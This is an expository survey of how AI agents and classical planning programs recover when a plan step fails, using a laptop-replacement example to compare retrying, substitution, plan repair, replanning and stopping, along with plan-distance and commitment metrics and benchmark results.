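# Testing whether AI agents can repair a plan when a step turns out to be impossible

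## Plans, blocked steps and why recovery is a separate skill

Plan recovery is an agent's ability to reach its goal, or to stop for a good reason, after a step in its plan turns out to be impossible. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 1970s, when PLANEX, a companion program to the robot system STRIPS, watched for failures during execution and requested a new plan when repeating the action would not work. Tests of this ability in agents that run on large language models are much newer. They give the agent a task, make one step fail, and record what it does next.

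A run is nominal if every tool and step works as the plan assumes, and off-nominal if at least one does not. An agent can do very well in nominal runs and badly in off-nominal ones, and a test made up only of nominal runs will not reveal this weakness.

### Plans, dependencies and agents

In planning research, an action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a set of actions, in a workable order, that leads from the current state of the world to one in which the goal holds. A step depends on an earlier one when its preconditions rely on the earlier step's effects. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, draws a plan as a graph with an arrow from each step to every step that depends on it.

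*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) describes an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function or service the model can call, such as a database query or a booking form. The model calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next call. Its plan may be a written list or only a few remarks in its reasoning, in which case a tester has to infer the plan from what the agent does.

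One example will serve throughout. An employee's laptop has broken, and an agent must send a replacement.

| Step | Action | Relies on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the employee's address | – | The agent knows where to send the laptop |
| 2 | Check stock | – | The agent knows that a suitable laptop is available |
| 3 | Reserve a laptop | 2, 4 | The warehouse holds one laptop for this employee |
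| 4 | Get approval | – | A manager has authorised the replacement |
| 5 | Book the courier | 1, 3 | A courier will collect the laptop and deliver it |
| 6 | Notify the employee | 5 | The employee knows when to expect it |

The step numbers are only labels. Step 3 depends on step 4, so an agent that follows them in order will try to reserve a laptop before anyone has approved it. Eight different orders satisfy all the dependencies.

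### The courier refuses

Suppose the agent has completed steps 1 to 4, and the courier then refuses the booking. Step 5 is now a blocked step, which is a planned action that the agent can no longer carry out or that no longer has its intended effect.

The refusal could have two causes, and Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, build their benchmark on the difference. Internal errors are the agent's own mistakes, such as passing the wrong arguments to a function. External errors, called external faults here, arise for reasons beyond the agent's control. For example, a flight-booking service may have no flight that meets the traveller's criteria, so the agent must try another carrier. The courier's message might read "address not accepted" in both cases. If the agent got the postcode wrong, it should correct the call and resend it, but if the courier does not serve that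 district, rewording the call will not help and the agent has to change its plan. A tester needs to know which of these happened to tell which ability the agent has shown.

External faults also differ in how visible they are and how long they last. An explicit fault returns an error message, while a silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a booking confirmation for a collection date that has already passed. A transient fault disappears on retry, while a permanent fault lasts for the rest of the run. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these distinctions into four kinds of fault, each requiring a different response from the agent. A permanent silent fault is particularly hard to handle because there is no error message and retrying returns another wrong result.

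Tewari follows the arrows to find how far the damage spreads. A broken step puts in doubt itself and every step that relies on it, directly or through other steps. For the courier booking, that means steps 5 and 6. Had the stock check been wrong instead, the set would have been steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. If every step is equally likely to break, the average size of this set is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of ordered pairs in which one step relies on the other. The laptop plan has six steps and 11 such pairs, so its average is about 2.8. Six unrelated errands would give 1, and six steps in a single chain would give 3.5. These figures describe the worst case, since the later steps remain valid if another action can supply the same effect as the broken one.

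Sometimes a change in the world doesn't affect the rest of the plan, such as if the manager goes on leave after approving the request. *The Complexity of Modified Instances*, a 2004 analysis of how far an old solution helps with a changed problem, therefore checks whether the rest of the old plan still works from the new state before searching for a new one. This check takes a single pass through the remaining actions. In the laptop case it fails immediately, because the next action is the one the courier has refused.

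### Five ways to respond

The agent can retry by sending the same booking again, which helps only if the fault is transient. Software around the model often handles retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several agent frameworks with ready-made handlers for failed tools, including a Google plugin that retries up to three times and adds guidance for the model to reflect on. An agent may therefore recover from a transient fault without relying much on the model's own judgement.

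The agent can substitute one action for another. A second courier collects from the same warehouse and delivers to the same address, so step 5 still has the same effect and step 6 can go ahead as planned.

Plan repair changes part of the existing plan and keeps the rest. If no courier will deliver to the employee's home this week but one serves the regional office, the agent can look up the office address, book a delivery there, and tell the employee to collect the laptop. The approval and the reservation stay unchanged. Replacing one step tends to require other changes, as it does here, because the replacement is rarely identical to the original. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a traveller whose replacement flight lands later than the cancelled one, which rules out a museum visit that was otherwise feasible.

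Replanning makes a new plan from the current state without trying to keep the old one. The agent works out again how to get this employee a working laptop, and might decide to order one from a shop near the employee's home and release the one in the warehouse. The reservation and the approval still exist, so the new plan has to deal with them. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compares replanning with plan repair, which use quite different algorithms.

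Finally, the agent can stop and report, which is justified when no permitted route to the goal remains. Suppose the only courier still available charges more than the manager approved, and the manager will not raise the limit. Paying anyway would get the laptop delivered, but the agent is not permitted to do that. It should report what failed and what it tried, and mention that a laptop is still on reserve. Yuan and colleagues accept a finding that a trip is impossible only when no itinerary meets the traveller's original requirements, and they do not allow an agent to relax those requirements without saying so. They also point out that failing to find a repair does not prove that none exists, so an agent that gives up after two attempts does not justify stopping just by reporting the failure politely.

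Researchers classify responses to a failed step in different ways. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses three responses (retry, switch to another tool, abstain) and designs each test episode so that a particular one is appropriate. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's next move after a tool breaks into replacing, altering, retrying and refusing. Tewari leaves out retrying because his model begins with actions that have already become impossible. Comparing percentages across studies by their labels is risky, since "switch" in one study can cover both substitution and repair as defined here.

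### Plan distance

A swap of couriers plainly disturbs the plan less than an order from a shop does. Plan distance puts a number on the difference. It counts the actions removed from the old plan and adds the actions that are new:

*D*(old, new) = (actions in old but not in new) + (actions in new but not in old)

Swapping one courier for another removes one action and adds one, so the distance is 2. Switching to delivery at the regional office removes the home booking and the home delivery notice, and adds an address look-up, an office booking and a collection notice, so the distance is 5. A small distance means high plan stability, which Fox and colleagues argued is worth having.

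*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) gives three reasons to mind a large distance between the old plan and the new one, even if the laptop still arrives. First, other people or programs may have built their own plans around the old one and need to be notified of the changes, such as an employee who has arranged to be at home on Thursday. Second, a supervisor may want an explanation. Third, if the planner has incomplete information about the world, each new action may need to be checked.

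Plan distance depends on how finely one describes an action. If the notice to the employee names the courier, the swap also changes step 6 and the distance rises to 4. Yuan and colleagues count changed slots in an itinerary, such as the hotel for a given city, so replacing one item with another counts as one edit, whereas the plan distance would be 2.

Distance also has a more serious weakness: it ignores the order of actions. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a plan of two actions. Reversing them gives a distance of zero from the original, although the result may be quite different. In the laptop plan, an agent could notify the employee before booking the courier. The distance would still be zero, but the employee would have heard about a delivery that nobody had arranged. One remedy the paper describes is to compare causal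 links as well, which record which step supplies which condition to which later step. A small distance also doesn't show that a plan works. Deleting the courier booking and changing nothing else gives a distance of 1, which is lower than the swap's, but the laptop stays in the warehouse. Distance is useful only for choosing among plans that reach the goal.

### What recovery consists of

Recovery breaks down into several pieces of work, and an agent can fail at any of them.

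The agent has to notice the fault. An error message makes this easy. Without one, the agent must compare the result with what it had reason to expect and recognize, for example, that a collection date in the past makes no sense.

The agent then has to find out what else the fault has invalidated. If it books a courier to the regional office but still sends the original message telling the employee to wait at home, it has fixed the blocked step but missed that the message is now wrong.

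To find another route, the agent often has to search. It may have to discover that a second courier exists, learn how its booking tool works, and supply details the first one didn't require. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the agent looks for alternatives among more than four thousand functions. Carrying out the new route is ordinary task work, except that the agent starts from a half-finished state and the new steps can fail too.

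The last piece is cleaning up side effects, which is easy to overlook because the goal may already look complete. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout, tries again, and charges the customer twice. In the laptop example, the same sequence would send two couriers to the warehouse. An agent that is unsure whether a booking went through should check before repeating it. If an earlier step did leave an unwanted effect, the agent may need a compensating action to cancel it, such as releasing the reserved laptop after ordering from a shop. Some effects cannot be cancelled, such as an email to the employee, which the agent can correct but not unsend.

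Very little of this comes up in a nominal run. The agent calls a tool, gets roughly the result it expected, and moves to the next step. It may well get some practice at noticing errors, since agents make malformed calls and have to fix them, but it has no reason to trace dependencies, look for a second courier or undo anything. One agent might have learned only a workable order for the six steps, while another has learned that the courier booking depends on the reservation and the address. The two can make identical calls in a nominal run and differ only when the courier refuses.

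Sah and colleagues object to reporting a single success rate because it mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to recover from a fault. In their main experiment, two small open models completed about 84% of fault-free runs. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only about 47% of the cases where the matching fault-free run had succeeded.

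## How planning programs repair a broken plan

A language model can carry out the laptop plan without writing down which steps depend on which, but a planning program needs those dependencies to plan. Its repair algorithm therefore specifies what a correct repair involves. Repair algorithms differ in how much of the old plan they are designed to keep, and some even differ in what counts as a repair.

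### PLANEX and the triangle table

STRIPS made plans for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room, and PLANEX carried out those plans. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) wanted PLANEX to respond to failures and skip any step that had become unnecessary. Making a whole new plan after every step would achieve both, but in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) thought this would take too much computation.

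PLANEX instead uses a table of the conditions each step needs and the earlier steps that supply them. A step can rely only on what comes before it, so the filled cells form a triangle. The table below covers the end of the laptop plan, after the agent has looked up the address, checked stock and obtained approval. It omits effects that no later step uses.

| Needed for | True at the start | Supplied by reserving | Supplied by booking | Supplied by notifying |
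|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a laptop | Laptop in stock; approval given | | | |
| Book the courier | Address known; courier serves that address | Laptop on reserve | | |
| Notify the employee | – | – | Delivery booked | |
| Goal | – | – | Delivery booked | Employee informed |

Whether the plan can continue from a given step depends on a rectangle of the table that Fikes and colleagues call a kernel. It covers that step's row and all the rows below it, but only the columns to the left of the column the step itself fills. The kernel contains every condition that the remaining steps need but do not produce. The kernel for the courier booking has three conditions: the agent knows the address, the courier serves it, and a laptop is on reserve. The kernel for the notice has only one, a booked delivery.

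After each action PLANEX tests the kernels, starting from the goal and working backwards:

1. If every condition in the goal row holds, the task is finished.
2. Otherwise, test the kernel of the last step, then the one before it, and so on.
3. At the first kernel that holds, carry out that step and return to 1.
4. If no kernel holds, ask STRIPS for a new plan.

When nothing goes wrong, PLANEX executes the steps in order. If a colleague has already booked a courier, the kernel for the notice holds, so PLANEX skips the booking and goes straight to the notice. If the booking fails while its three conditions still hold in the program's records, PLANEX tries the same booking again, which is the right response to a temporary fault. The published algorithm sets no limit on attempts, so if the fault were permanent, PLANEX would retry forever unless something corrected the records.

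Fikes gave that job to the routines that moved the robot. In his worked example, which describes an expected run and not an actual trial, the robot has to push three boxes together using a map with three errors. It bumps into a box that is missing from the map, photographs it, adds it to the map, and tries the same move by another route. The box it was looking for is not where the map shows it, so the robot takes another picture and corrects the location. That box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips the push. The robot then finds that a door shown as open on the map is shut. No kernel holds at that point, so PLANEX calls for a new plan.

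The same thing happens when the courier does not serve the employee's district. Once the agent records that fact, the kernels for the booking and the reservation fail, and the other two fail because no delivery exists. PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, which may produce a short detour back to the old plan. The kernel for the notice requires only a booked delivery. Booking a second courier meets that requirement, and the old plan resumes with the notice. PLANEX needs no special rule about substitutes, because the table already records what the blocked step was for.

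The 1972 version can sometimes avoid calling STRIPS. It stores the plan with variables instead of names, so "book this courier" becomes "book some courier that serves the address". If a robot finds the door between the second and third rooms locked, PLANEX can reuse the stored step to send the robot through a fourth room instead.

### Removing actions and adding others

Getting back to a kernel mostly means adding steps, but sometimes an old step has to be removed. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt (2005), in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, give the example of someone who is about to drive to a meeting and finds a flat tyre. Adding a tyre change repairs the plan. But if the meeting is important and changing the tyre would make the driver late, it is better to remove the drive and add a taxi ride. They therefore describe repair as removing and adding actions, which a program can do in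 any order. The program keeps a record of the partial plans it has already tried so that it doesn't return to them.

Adding actions to a broken plan is ordinary planning, but choosing which to remove is harder because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the plan's length. One repair program considers only groups of actions at the edges of the plan: those that rely on the starting state, and those that produce a goal or an effect no other action uses. It starts with single actions and uses the planner's heuristic to quickly estimate how much work it would take to complete the plan without each one. The planner then tries to complete the most promising trimmed plan. If every candidate fails, the program expands the groups to include actions linked by dependencies and tries again. If repair keeps failing, it eventually discards the whole plan and replans from scratch.

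In the laptop example, the agent can repair the plan by removing only the courier booking and adding a new one. If it responds to the refusal by starting again from the stock check, it removes far more of the plan than it needs to.

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt tested the method on more than 250 problems about moving balls, packages and rocket passengers. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases, and for some of the ball problems, planning from scratch found no plan within 200 seconds. The repaired plans were slightly longer. For example, if a robot's plan takes a ball from A to B and the ball now has to go to C, the program can keep the old plan and add three actions that take the ball from B to C, for a total of six. It could instead remove the trip to B and add four actions, for a total of four. The program chooses the first option because it leaves less to plan.

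Some older systems repair a plan only by adding steps to it. O-Plan, as van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe it, inserts a ready-made repair, such as changing a tyre, and then resumes the original plan. It cannot recover from a failure that requires removing steps from the plan.

### Finding the closest valid plan

Neither method guarantees the smallest possible change to the plan. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, get that guarantee by translating the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs. Any planner that minimises cost can then solve it, so no new repair program is needed.

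The translation assigns a penalty of 1 to each departure from the old plan. Actions from the old plan carry no penalty, up to the number of times they appeared there. Each extra repetition adds 1, as does each action that wasn't in the old plan. Once the planner has a complete plan, it must take a dummy "give up" action for every old action it left out, which also adds 1. The total penalty therefore equals the plan distance defined earlier, and Saetti and Scala prove that the solution with the lowest total penalty is a valid plan at the minimum distance. The size of the translated problem grows only in proportion to the size of the original problem and plan.

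In the laptop example, these values add up to the distances worked out earlier, 2 for a second courier and 5 for delivery to the regional office. The planner would choose a second courier if one serves the district. If none does, it would choose delivery to the regional office, unless another repair has a total below 5.

The plan closest to the old one may take longer to carry out. In the paper's example, an agent walking across a grid towards a key meets a wall that was not visible when it planned. A direct route around the wall takes six moves and has a distance of 11 from the old plan. Going back a square and rejoining the old path takes eight moves but has a distance of 7, so it is the optimal repair.

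For their experiments, Saetti and Scala took problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and changed the starting state by executing one, two or five random actions. Each planner had half an hour per problem. A* and Delfi1 return only optimal plans, whereas Lama and BFWS, as used here, stop at the first plan they find.

| Planner | Solved by replanning | Solved by repair |
|---|---|---|
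| A* | 181 | 193 |
| Delfi1 | 243 | 222 |
| Lama | 247 | 250 |
| BFWS | 173 | 186 |

Minimum-distance repair was therefore about as feasible as replanning, and the better method depended on the planner and the size of the disturbance. With A*, repair solved 75 problems and replanning 60 after one random action, but after five, repair solved 53 and replanning 59. Saetti and Scala suspect that the old actions become less relevant as the situation changes, while the repair method still tries to reuse them. Lama and BFWS showed no comparable decline.

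The gain in stability was much clearer. In Agricola, a farming domain, Delfi1's new plans had an average distance of 28.5 from the old plan, compared with 5.2 for its repaired plans. But the guarantee covers only planners that find an optimal solution. In Termes, a construction domain with very long plans, Lama's repaired plans were further from the old plan (1,028) than its new plans were (683).

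### Repair in hierarchical plans

The approaches so far treat a plan as a collection of actions. Many planners instead use a hierarchy, breaking each task into subtasks and those into actions. Each way of breaking down a task is called a method. "Replace the laptop" might consist of "secure a laptop" (check stock, get approval, reserve) and "deliver it". One method for "deliver it" is home delivery (look up the home address, book a courier, notify the employee), and another is collection from the office. When the courier refuses, the program can redo "deliver it" with the other method and leave "secure a laptop" unchanged.

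Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, studied three programs that do this. (HTN stands for hierarchical task network.)

SHOPFixer keeps a graph of the causal links between steps. After a disturbance, it uses the graph to find the first action or method whose conditions will fail, even if it comes much later in the plan. It then goes back to a decision higher in the tree and rebuilds the affected branch without changing the actions already executed.

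IPyHOPPER does less work in advance. It returns to the task that produced the failed action and tries the other methods for that task, moving up the tree only when all of them fail. It then simulates the rest of the plan. If a later action fails in the simulation, it repairs the plan from there and simulates again, until the simulation reaches the end of the plan or no options remain.

REWRITE builds a new planning problem whose solution must begin with exactly the actions already executed. It adds the disturbance to the last of those actions as an extra effect, so that the new problem accounts for what happened. An ordinary hierarchical planner then solves the new problem. REWRITE does not try to keep the unexecuted part of the old plan.

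These designs lead to different definitions of a repair. Suppose the agent has already looked up the home address when it learns that no courier goes there. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can abandon home delivery halfway and begin office collection. REWRITE does not allow this, because the full sequence of actions would contain a look-up of the home address followed by the whole office method, and no method produces such a sequence. Zaidins and colleagues found a case of this kind in the Satellite domain, where an instrument loses its calibration just before it takes an image. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER calibrate it again, but REWRITE finds no repair because in that domain an observation always comes between two calibrations.

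SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER handle the conditions attached to methods differently. Suppose a plan uses home delivery, which is only for employees who work from home, and the employee returns to the office before delivery begins. A courier could still deliver to the house, so IPyHOPPER accepts the plan. SHOPFixer counts it as broken because the condition for choosing home delivery no longer holds. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair SHOPFixer can, as well as some that SHOPFixer cannot. REWRITE and SHOPFixer each allow some repairs that the other excludes.

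Anyone who grades an agent faces the same choice between comparing its full list of actions with a written procedure and checking only whether each action was possible. The first approach penalizes an agent for sensibly changing its method halfway through, while the second misses the mistake when an agent keeps following a procedure that no longer applies.

To compare performance, Zaidins and colleagues introduced one random disturbance into each of 3,500 plans and allowed 300 seconds for each repair. The test problems included Openstacks, which is about filling factory orders, Rovers, which is about collecting data on another planet, and Satellite, which is about scheduling observations.

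| Domain | Problems | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,455 | 1,500 |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 973 | 925 | 902 |
| Satellite | 1,000 | All | All | 60–85% |

IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on the easier problems, even though it runs in interpreted Python and SHOPFixer in compiled Lisp. IPyHOPPER's times also varied more. On the larger Rovers and Openstacks problems, SHOPFixer's graph saved more time than it added, and all 45 of IPyHOPPER's failures in Openstacks were timeouts. REWRITE was usually the slowest because it derives the whole plan again, including the part already executed.

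The ranking calls for some caution because the team includes developers of SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, and it had to write its own version of REWRITE because no working one was available. The team advises taking REWRITE's speed "with a large grain of salt", since REWRITE's original designers had not yet tried to make it efficient.

The programs also failed for different reasons. In Rovers, REWRITE usually proved that no repair existed under its definition, while IPyHOPPER usually ran out of time. Both count as failures in a success rate, but only the proof would justify stopping. Even then, a repair may still exist under another definition, as the case of the uncalibrated instrument shows.

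### The worst case and the usual case

Repair looks as if it ought to be easier than planning, because most of the work is already done. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that no such saving is guaranteed. They compare two yes-or-no questions:

- *Planning:* does any plan solve this problem?
- *Conservative modification:* given an old plan that solved another problem, does any plan solve this one and keep at least *k* of the old steps?

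The second question is in general at least as hard as the first, because the first is the special case where *k* is zero and the old plan imposes no requirement. In their general setting, both questions are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. Having an old plan therefore does not provably make the problem easier in the worst case.

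Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler identify a restricted class of problems for which finding a plan takes only polynomial time, but conservative modification, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even when the old and new problems have the same starting state and their goals differ in a single fact. The extra difficulty comes from having to keep old steps, since a program that needs only a valid plan can use the first one it finds.

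Summaries of this result tend to omit that Nebel and Koehler proved it only for two versions of modification, both of which preserve the order of the surviving steps. A third version, the closest of the three to plan distance, ignores order and only counts shared steps. They could not find a class of problems with the same gap for this version.

It also follows that a program cannot, in general, efficiently find the largest reusable part of the old plan before filling in the rest. Finding that part is itself PSPACE-hard. Practical programs instead make a plausible guess about what to remove, try to complete the plan without it, and remove more if that fails.

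Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* confirms that having a plan for a similar problem does not make planning easier in the worst case. But it finds that planning becomes easier if the stored case includes more information about the old problem than just a plan, and if the old and new domains are similar.

Repair can still be faster on most problems that arise, since a worst-case result describes the hardest instances and a single refused booking usually leaves most of a plan intact. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt say their repair method was faster because the planner receives a much smaller problem than the original after the removal step. Their test problems favoured repair, however, since each involved only a few changes, such as one ball in a different room. Even on these problems, starting from the old plan could lead to more dead ends. On one logistics problem, the planner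 backtracked 228 times when repairing and 45 times when starting from scratch.

Nebel and Koehler conclude that a program should keep as many steps as possible only when those steps matter in themselves, for instance because others have made commitments that depend on them. If only speed matters, the program should reuse whichever steps are convenient and drop the rest.

### What these programs take for granted

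All these programs start with a model of every available action, including its preconditions and effects. In Fikes's account, the remaining steps are guaranteed to complete the task if a kernel holds in the robot's actual surroundings and actions have the effects the model describes. A tool-using agent often has only a short prose description of each tool. The courier tool's description might explain how to format an address but omit the districts served. The agent then learns the missing precondition from the refusal, provided the error message gives the reason.

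The programs also need information about the current state. In the 2025 comparison, each program received the state that resulted from the disturbance, and the 1971 robot had a camera. An agent has little besides the results of its own tool calls, so a silent fault corrupts the records it would use to detect the problem. Suppose the booking tool returns a confirmation but no courier is coming. With that false confirmation in its records, PLANEX would follow its algorithm correctly: it would evaluate the kernel for the notice as true, notify the employee, evaluate the goal row as true and stop. IPyHOPPER's simulation would not help either unless the simulator reproduced the fault, and an agent seldom has a safe copy of a courier's system in which to test a booking.

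Finally, the planner has a complete list of actions from the beginning, so REWRITE can prove that no repair exists. An agent searching a large catalogue of tools may not have found the second courier yet.

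## Deciding whether the right response is to repair, replan or stop

After the courier refuses, the agent could still get the employee a working laptop by using a second courier, sending it to the regional office or ordering one from a shop. Someone has to decide whether these responses are equally good before a tester can score them. Planning researchers have proposed several standards for comparing plans, but different standards can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

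### The case for staying close to the old plan

Fox and colleagues argued in 2006 that a new plan should resemble the one it replaces. As Talamadupula and colleagues summarise it, their reasoning involves measurable factors, such as planning time and plan quality, and factors that are harder to measure, such as the mental effort of people following the plan and the strain on the system carrying it out.

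Fox and colleagues tested plan repair by adding a repair strategy to an existing planner, LPG, and comparing it with planning from scratch. In one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%, according to Tewari's summary. Replanning sometimes kept as little as 15–20% of the old plan. Repair could also be faster, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem.

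These experiments changed the starting state or the goals before execution began, so the planner never faced a half-finished task. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, repeated the comparison with random disturbances partway through the plan. They tested their own program, SHOPFixer, and an extended version of the LPG repair program on more than 700 problems from three domains. With both programs, repaired plans were closer to the original than new plans were. Repairing was substantially faster than replanning with SHOPFixer, but with LPG it was clearly faster only in Openstacks. In the other two domains, LPG usually finished in a few hundredths of a second either way, so there was little time to save.

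Goldman and colleagues also object to plan distance because it treats switching from one truck to another as just as large a change as switching from a truck to a boat. They prefer a measure based on file compression. If two plans are similar, a program can compress them together into little more space than one plan needs alone. This measure detects partial similarities that a count of actions misses, though a tester would find the score harder to explain to someone whose agent had lost points.

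Both sets of experiments show that repair keeps more of the old plan, but neither shows that anyone benefits from it. Fox and colleagues argued that stable plans make agents more predictable to one another, but *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) points out that they never tested this with several agents sharing an environment.

### Commitments to other people and agents

William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati proposed a different standard in 2005. They judged a new plan by the commitments it keeps, however many of its actions are new. Talamadupula and colleagues, a group that included both of them, later listed four sources of commitments. All four can arise in the laptop task:

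- The plan changes the world in which others make their plans. Once the agent reserves a laptop, nobody else can have it.
- Others build their own plans on it, as when the employee arranges to be at home on Thursday.
- Someone has limited the cost or the time, as the manager did by approving a maximum price.
- The agent has already paid to set something up, such as a collection slot it cannot get refunded.

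In the group's main example, one Mars rover relies on another to send its results back to base. The second rover can change the rest of its plan as long as it still sends the data. By the same reasoning, if the employee will be at home only on Thursday, a second courier who comes on Friday is a poor choice, even though the plan distance is only 2. Switching to a shop that delivers on Thursday changes more of the plan but keeps the commitment.

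A plan that keeps most of the old actions can still break more commitments than a plan made from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues tested this in *The Metrics Matter!* with 48 problems set in an automated warehouse, where packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. They gave the same planner three instructions: find any valid plan, lose as few of the old actions as possible, or break as few commitments as possible. Finding any valid plan was orders of magnitude faster than the other two. Trying to keep the old actions produced the plans most similar to the old ones, but those plans generally broke the most commitments.

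They suggest this happens because even a very similar plan has to differ somewhere, and the lost actions may be the ones others were relying on. Some of the remaining actions may also no longer have the effect others expected. The result comes from one planner and one domain, which the team designed itself. It also depends on a broad definition of commitment, since every time a forklift held a package counted as one, with the same penalty as a missed delivery to a packager. A study that counted only explicit promises might find a smaller conflict.

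Babli and colleagues give an example of how the conflict arises. Agent A plans to deliver a package to a city by van. Agent B plans to pick up that van there at time 500 and drive it to a village that only vans can reach. A's driver then becomes unavailable and the van turns out to be in a nearby village, but a new driver and a truck are available.

| A's new plan | Plan distance | A finishes at | Effect on B |
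|---|---|---|---|
| New driver takes the truck | 10 | 354 | Loses 368 time units fetching the van |
| New driver walks to the van and takes it | 14 | 442 | None |

Plan distance favours the truck, as does A's own finishing time. Taking the van costs A 88 time units and saves B 368.

Babli and colleagues measure how much a new plan reuses the old plan's objects, giving partial credit for another object of the same type. In 60 randomised trials with two agents each, repair guided by this measure caused fewer disruptions to the other agent than stability-based repair or replanning. However, they used a different planner for each approach, which may explain some of the difference.

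Reusing the same van is only a proxy for keeping a promise, useful mainly when A doesn't know what B is relying on. If A knows, it can protect that commitment directly, as the planner in the warehouse study did. A tester therefore has to decide how much to tell the agent, because it would be unfair to penalise an agent for breaking an arrangement it couldn't have discovered.

### Revising a traveller's itinerary

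In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared full replanning, plan repair and direct editing on the same disrupted itineraries. In 500 cases, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. A valid itinerary still existed in 375 of them. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that the trip was impossible. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all were repairable.

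The full replanner, LLM-Z3, used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. IPyHOPPER repaired the plan hierarchically without a language model. The third method, adapted from a dataset called iTIMO, had a language model add, replace or delete individual items. The researchers ran the first and third methods with three models each. The results for single disruptions were:

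| Method | Model | Valid repairs (of 375) | Correct refusals (of 125) | Total (of 500) | Average edits | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 360 | 125 | 485 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 338 | 85 | 423 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Full replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 332 | 123 | 455 | 6.6 | 65% |
| IPyHOPPER | None | 359 | 125 | 484 | 1.0 | 93% |
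| Direct editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 314 | 125 | 439 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Direct editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 318 | 125 | 443 | 1.0 | 92% |
| Direct editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 275 | 60 | 335 | 1.0 | 92% |

Full replanning with Gemini and repair with IPyHOPPER were one case apart, and Yuan and colleagues rightly decline to rank them on that difference. But when a flight was cancelled, repair typically changed one booking, while full replanning changed six or seven.

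The last two columns count only successful repairs, so a method could look stable by failing on the cases that needed the most changes. To rule this out, Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's full replanning with IPyHOPPER on the 346 cases that both had repaired. The gap was just as large, at 6.8 edits for full replanning and 1.0 for IPyHOPPER. But the full replanner was not told to keep anything from the old itinerary, so its 65% describes replanning that ignores the old plan. A solver with a penalty for each change might keep far more.

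Which of the two DeepSeek methods scores higher depends on what counts as correct. Full replanning leads by 338 to 318 on repairs alone, but direct editing leads by 443 to 423 when correct refusals also count. This reversal depends on the share of impossible cases, which was a quarter of the 500. At the same success rates, full replanning would still lead on the combined score if fewer than one case in seven were impossible. It is therefore safer to report repairs and refusals separately, because a single total partly reflects how many impossible cases the tester chose to include.

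The refusal scores also cover only one kind of impossibility. A method could detect that a required hotel is unavailable but miss that no combination of the remaining flights and hotels fits the budget.

With two or three disruptions at once, full replanning with Gemini repaired 186 of the 200 itineraries, and IPyHOPPER repaired 178. Twelve of IPyHOPPER's 22 failures were timeouts. Direct editing repaired between 134 and 151, depending on the model. Full replanning now made about nine edits and kept 57% of the itinerary, while the other two methods made just over two edits and kept 86–87%. It's unclear whether replanning becomes the better choice as damage increases, because the groups used different itineraries, and Yuan and colleagues did not match them for difficulty.

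For single disruptions, finding a small change by editing the plan directly used 17 to 24 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as full replanning with the same model.

### When repair stops being worthwhile

In November 2026, Tewari turned the choice between repairing, replanning and stopping into a calculation. He is at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI. His work is theoretical and includes no experiments with agents. He ran extensive numerical checks to test whether his conclusions follow from his assumptions, but these cannot show whether the assumptions fit real agents.

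The calculation compares three values:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − σ*D*<sub>R</sub>
- Replan: *V* − *c*<sub>P</sub> − σ*D*<sub>P</sub>
- Stop: *W*

*V* is the value of completing the task with the best plan now available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The two *c* terms measure the computation needed to repair and to replan, and the two *D* terms measure how far the resulting plans are from the old one. The stability weight, σ, is the burden each changed action places on other people. *W* is the value of stopping, for example by handing the task to a person.

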